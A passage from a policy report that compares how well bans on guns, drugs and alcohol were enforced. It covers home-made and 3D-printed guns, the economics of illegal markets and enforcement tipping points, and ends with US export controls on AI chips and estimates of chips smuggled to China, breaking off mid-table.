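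Delaying access to guns matters if it keeps some people from having one when they commit a crime. Cook and colleagues found that when gun ownership in a county rose by one percentage point, the share of homicides committed with guns rose by about 0.16 percentage points. The evidence for robberies was weaker, and other changes in those counties could explain part of both results.

### Breaking a ban with a clear conscience

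Kaplan did not think people would obey a general gun ban. He pointed out that students who cheat in exams usually still believe cheating is wrong, but marijuana users saw nothing wrong with using the drug. He expected many gun owners to see nothing wrong with keeping their guns, especially as they had bought them legally and could cite self-defence or the Constitution. He thought a ban would turn millions of otherwise law-abiding people into criminals and lower their respect for the law in general.

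Kaplan also argued that the harms of a ban grow with the number of people who break it, while the benefits depend on the much smaller number who would have hurt someone. By his figures, Americans owned more than 100 million guns and used them to kill about 16,000 people a year, or about one person a year for every 6,000 guns. Police would therefore have to take thousands of guns from harmless owners to prevent one killing a year, and the most dangerous owners would probably be the last to comply. Juries might refuse to convict a householder who had shot a burglar with an illegal gun. Kaplan saw no way to disarm determined owners without searching every house, which he thought inconceivable in America.

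Banning only sales would avoid making criminals of existing owners, but Kaplan thought it would create a large illegal market serving ordinary people, which would take up police time and give sellers less reason to turn away robbers. He leaned towards a narrower law that barred young people and convicted criminals from having guns and made dealers check their customers. American law now largely follows that approach.

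Experience since 1979 supports his prediction about disobedience better than his prediction about cost. In 2013 New York State banned more types of assault weapon and required existing owners to register theirs. By mid-2015 owners had registered about 44,000, while the gun industry estimated that the state had around a million. Even if the industry's figure was several times too high, most owners ignored the law. But the police did not search for the guns, and some sheriffs openly refused to enforce the rule, so the disobedience made the law less effective but cost the state little money.

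Australia's ban also left many guns in private hands, and the government did not run an expensive campaign to find them. The ban was easier to obey than the one Kaplan feared. The government paid owners for their guns, and they could use the money to buy a legal rifle that served most of the same purposes. Far fewer Australians than Americans see owning a gun as a right or a necessary protection. Kaplan expected a ban on a narrower class of guns to work better than a ban on all of them.

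When disobedience is widespread, a government can therefore either tolerate it, as New York did, or pay for the informants, searches and trials that Kaplan described. A government that wants to find every gun must do the latter, which includes searching the homes of people who would never have hurt anyone.

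## Home-made and 3D-printed guns

Background checks, licences and registers all depend on someone selling or declaring a gun. Someone who makes a gun at home can avoid the shop, the check and the serial number. American federal law lets people make guns for their own use without marking them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. Few people used to make guns at home, because the work took expensive machinery. It has become much easier with kits of nearly finished parts and design files for 3D printers, which build solid objects in layers. Police and journalists call the resulting untraceable weapons "ghost guns".

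### Printable files and the export rules

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group co-founded by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down, arguing that posting them online could amount to exporting weapons data without a licence, since foreigners could download them. It relied on export rules that had once covered strong encryption. The group complied, but other websites already had copies.

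Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, arguing that it had a free-speech right to publish its files. An appeals court refused in 2016 to let it publish while the case continued, without deciding the free-speech question. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group post the files. A federal judge declared the settlement illegal in 2019, according to the technology news site TechSpot (2026). The government later put most of these files under the Commerce Department's export rules, which still require a licence to post some ready-to-print files on the open Internet.

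The files stayed in circulation throughout the dispute because nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. The same is true of downloadable AI models. The dispute may have kept the files off some well-known websites and deterred people who were only curious, but nobody has measured that effect.

California can sue anyone who knowingly distributes code for making guns, with some exceptions, and knowingly helping someone make a gun illegally is a crime there, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026).

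### Gun kits and the 2022 rule

Kits were easier to regulate than files because a company had to ship them. Federal law treats a gun's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm even when sold alone. Kit makers left that part slightly unfinished and argued that it was not yet a firearm, so they sold kits without a licence, a background check or a serial number.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that a kit counts as a firearm if a buyer can "readily" turn it into a working gun. The same test applies to an unfinished frame or receiver. The ATF considers the time, skill, equipment and extra parts a buyer would need. Kits stayed legal, but their sellers now had to follow the same rules as gun shops. The rule does not cover raw material, such as a plain block of metal.

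Gun makers and hobbyists challenged the rule, and two lower courts agreed that the Gun Control Act of 1968 did not cover any kits. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied on a kit that an ATF tester turned into a pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and having never seen the kit before. Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its purpose is clear, so a rifle in pieces is still a weapon. The Act also covers starter guns, which take about as much work to convert as this kit took to complete.

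Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had included weapons that someone could convert into working guns, but had not used similar language for frames and receivers. The majority rejected only the claim that the rule could not lawfully apply to any kit, so some kits may still be too incomplete to count as firearms.

The gun-rights outlet AmmoLand (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had reviewed the rule and decided to keep it. In August 2026, federal judge Reed O'Connor found its main definitions unconstitutional because they violate the right to bear arms and are too vague for people to know when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. The rule remains in force nationwide. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, the order protects only Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation,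 a gun-rights group, and covers four of Defense Distributed's products.

O'Connor's objection is hard to avoid. When Congress listed the features of an assault weapon in 1994, manufacturers knew exactly which ones to remove. A flexible word like "readily" makes such redesigns riskier, but it also makes it harder for honest sellers to know what is illegal.

### What police recovered before and after the rule

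Police reported recovering 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the Justice Department. Smoking Gun, a website about the gun industry, reports a total of 54,722 for 2022 and 2023, which implies about 27,200 in 2022. Recoveries therefore rose almost seventeenfold from 2017 to 2022, then by less than 1% in 2023, the first full year after the rule took effect.

That timing suggests the rule helped, but the figures are weak evidence. They count only guns that police recognised as home-made and reported, so some of the earlier growth probably came from better reporting. A gun found in 2023 may also have come from a kit sold years before. And some sellers ignored the rule. The Trace (2025), a news outlet that covers gun violence, checked 12 online retailers known for kits and found at least four still selling them, probably illegally.

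Results also varied from place to place:

- In California, which passed strict laws of its own, recoveries fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, The Trace (2024) reported. Recoveries of other crime guns fell far less.
- By 2025 California's total was 37% below its 2021 level, after a 17% fall in that year alone, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Those figures imply that recoveries barely changed in 2024.
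- San Diego County's recoveries fell from 210 in 2023 to 129 in 2024. The county credited enforcement, legal action and prevention work together, according to the Times of San Diego (2025).
- Chicago police have kept finding about 400 a year despite a state law that took effect in 2022, the Chicago Tribune found.

Home-made guns are still a small part of American gun crime. Weingarten (2025) calculated in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* that they made up 5.4% of the guns police traced in 2023 and were linked to 1.5% of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. The true homicide share is probably higher, because police never find the weapon in many killings. But most American criminals have little need to make a gun, because there are hundreds of millions they could buy, borrow or steal.

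Some people may have switched from kits to printers. The gun-control group Everytown collected police data from more than 50 cities and found that recoveries of printed guns rose sharply between 2020 and 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). Everytown says only 28 cities collect data on printed guns, so some of that rise may only reflect better counting. PBS noted that the federal figures do not separate printed guns from kits, so they can't show whether people switched.

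### Printers that refuse to print guns

The 2022 rule has little effect on people who print gun parts, because they don't need a kit seller. They still need a printer, which most people buy from a company. Police say the gun used to kill the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024 was probably printed, and legislators in several states have since proposed requiring printers to block the printing of gun parts.

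New York passed the first such law in May 2026. Printers sold in the state will need software that compares each design with a database of known gun parts and blocks close matches, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. A panel of experts must first work out how the software should do this. The requirement starts in 2029, or later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready, Fortune (2026) reported.

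California's law, AB 2047, became much weaker before it passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June draft, which would have required the state's Department of Justice to publish performance standards for the software and banned sales of any printer missing from an official list. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's analysis, also titled *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the bill would also have made it a crime to disable the software in order to make guns.

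The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September drops the list and the new crime. Under it, the department must wait for ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, to publish a standard for blocking software. If ASTM publishes one, the department has 24 months to issue rules based on it, and selling printers that don't comply will become illegal. If ASTM hasn't published the standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking and the ban may never take effect. Stevenson (2026) observed in *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* that the amended bill avoided all the technical problems.

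Opponents doubt that anyone can solve those problems. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites 3D-printing professionals who say that the technology does not exist and cannot be built. Colour copiers can already block the copying of banknotes, but they rely on patterns that central banks print on the notes for machines to detect. A gun part has no such mark, and its shape may resemble that of a harmless bracket or tool. Software that blocks only exact matches will miss altered designs, and extending it to anything similar will block many innocent ones.

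False alarms matter because so few printed objects are gun parts. Suppose people print a million objects and ten of them are gun parts. Software that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless designs would block about 10,000 harmless objects while stopping at most ten gun parts.

Some versions would also burden people who never trigger a false alarm. An early California draft included an option requiring printers to accept jobs from only one approved program, according to 3DTested. Hobbyists and engineers who prefer other software would have had to give it up. The final law makes some allowances, such as exempting printers used only to make film props. Moms Demand Action, a gun-control group that supported the bill, says it covers only future consumer sales and gives manufacturers time to comply.

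Limiting the law to future sales makes it easier to accept but slower to take effect. People will keep printing gun parts on printers they already own, just as magazines made before the 1994 ban stayed in use. Supporters can fairly argue that an imperfect barrier can still deter most people. But people willing to build a gun at home are probably more persistent than most, so blocking software may be most effective at stopping teenagers and others acting on impulse.

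The free-speech objection applies more strongly to controls on files than to rules for printers. Defense Distributed argued that a design is information, which the government generally may not stop people from publishing. Defenders of file controls answer that a file a printer can turn directly into a gun part is more like a tool than a text. The Supreme Court has not settled this question. A printer rule leaves people free to publish designs, although it requires the printer to check every design its owner wants to print.

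### Countries with strict gun laws

Someone with a file for a printed gun still needs ammunition, and metal parts if the gun is to last. An all-plastic gun probably melts after a few shots, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*. Printing is therefore a bigger problem for American law than for stricter systems. In the United States the frame or receiver is usually the only part that requires a background check, and most other parts are sold freely, so someone who prints that one part avoids nearly all federal control. European Union rules also cover barrels and other parts that have to withstand the force of a shot, and buyers generally need a licence for ammunition.

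Some places also ban the files. In 2015, the Australian state of New South Wales made it a crime to possess digital blueprints for guns, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Police can use such a law against someone they already suspect, but they are unlikely to find the files otherwise.

A Japanese case from 2014 shows that someone with a design file can make working guns at home even where gun laws are very strict. Police arrested a man who had printed several guns, at least two of which could fire real bullets, but they found no ammunition. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. In 2019, a man attacked a synagogue and a kebab shop in the German city of Halle with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. He killed two people, but his guns jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives.

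Organised groups can do more. Rebels in Myanmar have printed guns to fight the military government that seized power in 2021, but they control territory where they can run workshops. In peaceful countries with strict laws, home manufacture does not seem to have weakened gun control much so far. Japan still has fewer than ten gun killings in most years, and the licensed attacker at Bondi Beach owned his guns legally. But police rarely publish separate figures for printed guns, and printers keep getting better and cheaper.

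Ammunition may be easier to control than guns, since a 3D printer cannot make it and people who shoot regularly have to keep buying more. But the man who assassinated former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 made his own ammunition and built his gun from metal pipes, so neither a ban on gun files nor a printer that blocked gun parts would have stopped him.

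## How effort grows as less leakage is allowed

Bans on alcohol, drugs and guns all left some people able to get them illegally, and each government could have reduced this access further by spending more on enforcement. The extra spending needed depends largely on how buyers respond when enforcement raises the price. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) analyzes this relationship for drugs, though its model applies to any banned good with many buyers and sellers.

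### From enforcement to price and spending

The model assumes that competing sellers can all supply the good at the same cost per unit, c. Enforcement raises c. Competition keeps the price equal to c, since a seller who charged more would lose customers and one who charged less would lose money. A 10% rise in c therefore raises the price by 10%.

The effect on total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is negative because people buy less when the price rises. For small changes, measured in percent:

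change in total spending = (1 + e) × change in cost

Suppose users spend $1 billion a year on a drug and enforcement raises sellers' costs by 10%. If e is −0.5, users buy about 5% less but spend about $50 million more. If e is −1.5, they buy about 15% less and spend about $50 million less.

Sellers in this model make no profit on average, so everything users spend goes into supplying the drug, including compensating sellers for the risk of prison. When demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement therefore reduces drug use but draws more resources into the illegal trade. Becker and colleagues think the elasticity for illegal drugs is about −0.5, though they warn that no reliable estimates exist.

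Sellers also spend money on avoiding the police. This spending includes the cost of everything they do less efficiently than a legal business would, such as moving the product slowly to stay inconspicuous. Suppose a drug would cost $10 a gram to supply legally. A seller who spends another $10 a gram on avoidance loses a fifth of the drugs to the police and, for each gram lost, suffers a punishment as bad as paying $50. Each gram that reaches a buyer must then sell for $37.50 to cover the seller's costs. Spending $20 a gram on avoidance would halve the losses to a tenth, but the seller would then need $38.90 a gram, so the extra precautions aren't worthwhile.

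The extra precautions become worthwhile if the government doubles the punishment to $100. The seller then needs $44.40 with them and $50 without them. The price therefore rises by 19%, instead of the 33% it would have risen if sellers had not adapted.

The government's own costs also depend on elasticity. Some are fixed, but others grow with the number of sellers the police have to watch and punish. Suppose doubling police spending per gram sold raises the price by half. If e is −0.5, sales fall by 18%, so total police spending rises by 63%. If e is −2, sales fall by 56% and total police spending falls by 11%, even though each remaining seller faces twice as much enforcement.

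Becker and colleagues conclude that a ban on a good with inelastic demand is worth enforcing only if the good does great harm. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, a gram worth $100 to its user has to do more than $200 of harm to other people, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. A nerve agent would easily meet that condition, and people who believe a superintelligence could kill everyone would say that a superintelligence does too.

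Enforcement can reduce sellers' revenue even when demand is inelastic. Prieger and Kulick (2014), in *Violence in Illicit Markets*, show that this can happen if the government also punishes buyers, because fewer people then want the drug at any given price, or if a few large sellers dominate the market. The tobacco company Altria funded the study through a research firm, and Prieger and Kulick warn that enforcing a ban on menthol cigarettes would probably increase violence. These two exceptions weaken that warning, so the funding gives little reason to doubt the exceptions.

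Like punishing buyers, making a drug harder to find puts users off without giving dealers more money. But Caulkins and Reuter suspect that routine enforcement adds little to search times in a large market, where regular users know several dealers.

### Cutting use by half, by 90% and by 99%

The formula above works only for small changes. For large ones, the simplest assumption is that the elasticity e stays the same at every price. Enforcement must then multiply the price by s^(1/e) to cut use to a fraction s of its original level. If e is −0.5, cutting use to a tenth means multiplying the price by 0.1^(−2), or 100.

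| Cut in use | Price if e is −0.5 | Sellers' revenue if e is −0.5 | Price if e is −1.5 | Sellers' revenue if e is −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 4.6 times | 0.46 times |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 22 times | 0.22 times |

When demand is inelastic, cutting use by 99% instead of 90% removes only another 9% of the original use, but requires the price to rise a further hundredfold. When demand is elastic, each cut still requires a higher price, but the illegal trade's revenue falls.

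The most extreme figures are impossible. Americans were spending about $37.6 billion a year on cocaine when RAND studied the market in the early 1990s. A hundred times that would have been more than half of the American economy. Users would have run out of money or switched to something else long before spending reached that level.

Demand might instead follow a straight line, so that each extra dollar on the price cuts use by the same amount. If the elasticity is −0.5 at the starting price, use falls by half when the price doubles, by 90% when it reaches 2.8 times its starting level, and to zero when it triples. Sellers' revenue peaks when use has fallen by 25%, at only 12.5% above its starting level, and drops to 28% of that starting level when use has fallen by 90%. In such a market, moderate enforcement can leave illegal sellers with more revenue than either no enforcement or very strict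 enforcement would. Becker and colleagues describe a related case in which the best policy is either to leave the market alone or to eliminate it.

Some evidence suggests that demand becomes more elastic as prices rise. In studies called purchase tasks, researchers ask people how much cannabis they would buy at various prices. *Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products*, a review of these studies, describes two thresholds, a price above which demand becomes elastic and a higher "breakpoint" at which people stop buying. In one study, by Amlung and MacKillop, demand for illegal cannabis became elastic at about $14 a gram, or about $8 when legal cannabis was also available. These purchases were hypothetical, and people addicted to a drug might behave differently.

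On the other hand, people who keep buying under a strict ban may be those who care least about price. *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption*, a study of smokers in Brazil, used average prices in each state and estimated elasticities of about −0.9 for legal cigarettes and between −0.2 and −0.35 for illegal ones. The gap was much smaller when the study used the prices individual smokers paid. Illegal cigarettes in Brazil compete with legal ones, so their buyers may differ from people who would break a complete ban.

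Demand also becomes more elastic over time, as some users quit and fewer people start. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium use in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that found an elasticity of −0.48 in the short run and −1.38 in the long run. By those estimates, a lasting price rise would first increase spending on opium and later reduce it.

Nobody can measure demand at prices no market has had, so forecasts at those prices depend on the assumed shape of the demand curve. In *Design considerations for legalizing cannabis*, Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues tried to predict how much more cannabis Californians would use if legalisation made it far cheaper. In one scenario, use rose by 75–100% if the demand curve was a straight line and by 150–200% if demand had constant elasticity. Estimates of what it would take to cut use by 99% are at least as uncertain.

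The demand curve shows what price a government needs to cut use by a given amount, but not how much enforcement would produce that price. In the American cocaine market, the far tougher enforcement after 1980 seems to have added little to the price. Deep cuts in use may therefore be expensive, because tougher enforcement raises prices only a little and higher prices reduce use only a little.

### Taxing the good instead

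Becker and colleagues argue that a tax can reduce use as much as a ban and waste fewer resources. In the earlier example, the drug costs $10 a gram to supply legally and $44.40 illegally. If the government legalised the drug and taxed it at $34 a gram, legal sellers could charge $44, slightly less than illegal sellers need. Users would pay almost the same price as under the ban, but $34 of it would go to the government instead of covering sellers' costs of avoiding enforcement and risking prison.

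The police would still have to threaten to punish untaxed sellers, but few people would sell illegally when they could sell legally at a lower cost. Becker and colleagues think the government could even raise the price above its level under the ban by punishing untaxed sellers more heavily. They conclude that when demand is inelastic, the best tax would reduce drug use more than the best ban would.

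That conclusion depends on legalization not making people want the drug much more, and on the government being able to collect a very high tax. Caulkins and colleagues estimated that untaxed legal cannabis would cost about $40 an ounce in California, compared with $250–400 under prohibition. Keeping the price from falling would require a tax of $7–13 a gram. A cigarette tax of $3 a pack is $0.15 a gram, and smokers and smugglers already evade taxes of that size. Illegal tobacco is a substantial and growing problem in the United States, according to a paper co-written by Kleiman (2016).

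The tax might also need to raise the price far above its level under prohibition, since some people avoid a drug because it is illegal. The American Economic Association reports an estimate that legal cannabis in Australia would have to cost $158 a gram, about four times its price under prohibition, to keep teenagers from smoking more of it.

Advertising that persuades people not to want the drug has an advantage over taxes and enforcement because it lowers demand without raising the price. Becker and colleagues point out that advertising can be worthwhile even when demand is so inelastic that enforcement is not worthwhile. Like a tax, though, advertising suits a government that wants to reduce average use, and neither would stop a buyer who wants the good badly and can pay for it.

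### Catching every violator

A government that wants to prevent every instance of something fails if even one violator succeeds. Suppose 100 people independently try to break a rule and the authorities have a 99% chance of catching each one in time. The chance that they catch all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and on average one person gets through.

To be 95% confident of catching all 100 violators, the authorities have to reduce their chance of missing each one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. With 1,000 violators, they have to reduce it to about 1 in 20,000.

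This need not take 20 or 200 times as much effort. If two independent checks each catch 98% of violators, together they miss only 1 in 2,500, which gives a 96% chance of catching all 100. Airports combine passenger lists, scanners and locked cockpit doors partly for this reason. The hard part is making the checks independent, because one forged document or bribed official may defeat several at once.

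Reducing the number of violators also helps. If only five people try, a 99% chance of catching each gives a 95% chance of catching them all. A government could get from 100 to five by deterring most violators, or by controlling something that only a few people can obtain. But attempts add up over time. If 100 new people tried every year, a government with a 99% chance of catching each would have about one chance in 23,000 of catching everyone for ten years.

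Real violators copy each other, so they are not independent. If one finds a method the authorities cannot detect, others may use it too. Misses then cluster, which makes a clean record more likely than calculated but also makes each failure larger. A few years without a known violation are therefore weak evidence that the next violator will fail.

### When more enforcement leads to less punishment

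So far, stricter control has mostly required more effort. But enforcement strong enough to make most people obey can take less effort to maintain than enforcement too weak to change what they do.

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, gives the example of 1,000 commuters who can either pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 fine by parking illegally. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter has a 10% chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $3, so breaking the rule saves money. If almost everyone parks legally, the attendant can ticket every violator, so nobody saves money by parking illegally. Both situations are stable, even though the rule, the fine and the number of attendants are the same.

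The tipping point is at 300 violators, where each has a one-in-three chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $10. Above that number, illegal parking pays, so more people do it. Below it, violators lose money and stop, which raises the chance of a ticket for the rest.

Suppose the city starts with 1,000 violators and sends four attendants. Each violator's expected fine rises to $12, and total fines rise from $3,000 to $12,000 a day. Commuters gradually notice and start paying to park. Once fewer than 300 are parking illegally, three of the attendants can move to another car park, and the fourth can keep violations low while writing hardly any tickets. If the city sent only three attendants, it would collect up to $9,000 a day indefinitely without changing anyone's behaviour, because the expected fine would be only $9.

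Kleiman also describes how a single attendant could do the same job by always starting at the front of the car park. Anyone parked in the first 100 occupied spaces is certain to get a ticket, so commuters stop parking there and the attendant can cover the spaces further back. Announcing the policy in advance speeds this up, provided the city carries out its threat.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman reports that he and Beau Kilmer proved similar results using fairly minimal assumptions about how offenders behave. Extra enforcement can reduce both the number of violations and total punishment. A temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it pushes a system past its tipping point.

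Drug markets show that enforcement can be spread thinly when there are many offenders. In 1997, American state prisons held about 27,000 people mainly for marijuana offences, while at least 1.1 million people sold the drug. Caulkins and Reuter calculate that marijuana dealers sold for at least 40 years, on average, for each year they spent in prison. Street sellers of cocaine and heroin, by contrast, spent about a fifth of their time locked up. Lighter penalties for marijuana explain part of the difference.

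There is much less evidence that a government can tip a large drug market back to a small one. Police crackdowns have often moved dealers off the street, but about as much drug use can continue out of sight. In High Point, North Carolina, a city of 100,000 people, police built cases against established dealers and used the evidence to persuade them to quit. Caulkins and Reuter think credible threats like these may work better than mass arrests. But dealers who are addicted, or who have a criminal record and few other ways to earn money, have more to lose by stopping than a commuter who has to pay $10.

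### New markets and chokepoints

The parking example suggests that preventing a market from growing takes much less effort than shrinking it later. Caulkins and Reuter give two more reasons why enforcement may achieve more against a new drug than against an established one.

One is that experienced suppliers may be scarce. People learn high-level drug dealing mostly by working with an existing dealer, so the number of such dealers may grow more slowly than the number of users. For example, if users double every six months and dealers every year, there will be eight times as many users per dealer after three years. Arresting a dealer at that stage may leave some users without a supplier, whereas in an established market the remaining dealers can sell more.

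New users also tend to introduce their friends to a drug. Early in an epidemic, preventing one person from starting can therefore prevent several others from starting later, much as isolating an early case of an infectious disease does.

In 1995, methamphetamine was popular on the American West Coast but not widely used in Missouri, where it later became common. Legal products usually spread across the country much faster. Enforcement may have given Missouri an extra decade with little methamphetamine, though Caulkins and Reuter admit there is almost no direct evidence for this. They also list four drug epidemics that stopped growing around the time of a major supply disruption, including American heroin use in the 1970s and Australian heroin use in 2001. These epidemics might have levelled off without the disruptions.

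A chokepoint can keep enforcement effort low even when a good has millions of users. The supply of LSD in the United States dried up around 2001, after a few key producers were imprisoned. The trade was already in trouble because its dealers had relied on concerts by the Grateful Dead, which ended after the band's leader died in 1995, and then on concerts by Phish, which stopped touring in 2000.

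Few drugs have a chokepoint as narrow as that. Cocaine passes through the fewest hands when traffickers export it and smuggle it through other countries, but plenty of other criminals could do the same work. More people are involved closer to the source of a drug. In Afghanistan, more than two million people grew poppies or harvested opium in the mid-2000s.

The effort needed for control can also jump once producers find a way around the chokepoint, as methamphetamine producers did. The enforcement breaking point for AI computing facilities is meant to mark a similar jump.

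### The historical cases side by side

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Control sought | Effort | Leakage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US alcohol ban, 1920–33 | End the alcohol trade but allow drinking at home | About $26 million a year by the late 1920s | Drinking at an estimated 60–70% of its old level after several years | Poisoned liquor, corruption, lost taxes |
| US cocaine and heroin enforcement since 1980 | Keep most buyers out | About $30 billion a year on enforcement against all drugs by 2007 | A large market, with prices down about 80% by 2000 | Hundreds of thousands of prisoners, violence |
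| Quaaludes, 1973–84 | End production | A diplomatic campaign and falling quotas, cost unknown | Very little in the US | Some users probably switched to other sedatives |
| Methamphetamine ingredients since 1989 | Cut off illegal producers | $20 million a year to track the ingredients in the 1990s | Large but mostly temporary cuts in supply | Inconvenience for cold sufferers, production moved to Mexico |
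| Prescription opioids since 1970 | Supply patients and keep others out | Licences, records and quotas for the whole supply chain, cost unknown | Widespread diversion | Some users switched to heroin when controls tightened |
| Australian gun ban, 1996–97 | Remove certain rifles and shotguns | About A$300 million for 640,000 guns | Probably about 210,000 guns kept, possibly 960,000 | Owners later bought other kinds of gun |
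| US assault weapons ban, 1994–2004 | Stop new sales | No buyback, enforcement cost unknown | Older guns and magazines, legal near-copies | Manufacturers raised production before the ban |
| Chicago handgun ban, 1982–2010 | Keep most buyers out | Heavy police pressure on guns, cost unknown | About 1,400 gun sales a year in one neighbourhood | Buyers paid three to five times the legal price |
| US rules on gun kits since 2022 | Require checks and serial numbers | Cost unknown | 27,490 suspected home-made guns recovered in 2023 | Some makers may have switched to 3D printers |

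These figures are not enough to tell which government got the most control for its money. Five of the nine rows have no cost estimate. Of the rest, some are yearly budgets, while Australia's covers only a one-time payment to gun owners for their guns. Most also leave out the burdens on everyone else, such as years in prison or trips to the doctor for cold medicine.

The measures of leakage differ even more. One is an estimate of how much people drank, another is a count of guns that owners kept, and a third is a count of guns that police found. These are not on the same scale, so nobody can tell from them whether Prohibition leaked more than Australia's gun ban.

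We also can't work out the cost of each further cut in leakage by comparing these cases. Quaaludes were easier to control than cocaine mainly because they came from a few factories, not because the American government chose a different degree of control. To measure how costs rise, researchers would need to see one government enforce the same ban at several levels while little else changed. The closest evidence is research on American cocaine enforcement, which covers only small changes. RAND estimated that an extra $246 million of domestic enforcement would cut cocaine use by 1%. Multiplying that by 90 would give the cost of a 90% cut only if the last users were as easy to deter as the first.

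None of these governments organised its enforcement around preventing every instance, so the cases provide no direct evidence of how much effort that would take. They provide almost no evidence about preventing large holdings either. The nearest example, the four-gun limit for most recreational hunters in New South Wales, has not yet taken effect.

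## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This was the first large attempt by any government to control an input to AI. Companies can still sell the chips in the United States and many other countries, so officials have to stop buyers there from passing them on to China.

### A narrow supply chain

Few companies can carry out any given step in making an AI chip. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that a designer such as Nvidia uses technical data from a factory to lay out the circuits for that factory's process. Moving to another factory therefore means reworking the design. The factory prints the circuits on silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them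 to China.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Almost as few companies make the memory for these chips. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. The last manufacturing step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. American export rules also apply to foreign products that depend on American technology, so they cover chips made in Taiwan.

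After leaving the factory, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion. Governments closed the factories that made Quaalude powder, but the United States cannot do the same with AI chips because its own companies need them. Export controls, like opioid licensing, are therefore weakest after the sale.

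### Changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed below those levels, and a year later the Commerce Department widened the rules. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slower still. Unlike the gun makers who redesigned rifles to get around the assault weapons ban, Nvidia had to give up performance.

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Those chips could together do about as much arithmetic as 220,000 H100s, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $80,000 per H100-equivalent, about twice the price of an actual H100. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because the chip is better at running trained models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

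The Trump administration then loosened the rules. In May 2025 it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for a worldwide licensing system from President Biden's last weeks in office. In July it allowed H20 sales again, though China responded by restricting imports. President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that these sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term. They saw no sign that the sales were weakening China's drive to replace American chips with its own.

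In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) confirms that a new rule covers Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes, which took effect on November 19:

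- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt, but exporters must report them.

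The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's arithmetic speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. Data centres have to check their customers' identities and ultimate owners. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang left the company in November and returned the same month. Nvidia then announced larger compliance programmes, days before Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

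### How many chips reached China illegally

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000 chips. It is easy to confuse with the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, which counts H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built its estimate on an earlier one by the think tank CNAS (2025), which covered only 2024.

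| Estimate | Period | Chips | 90% range | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
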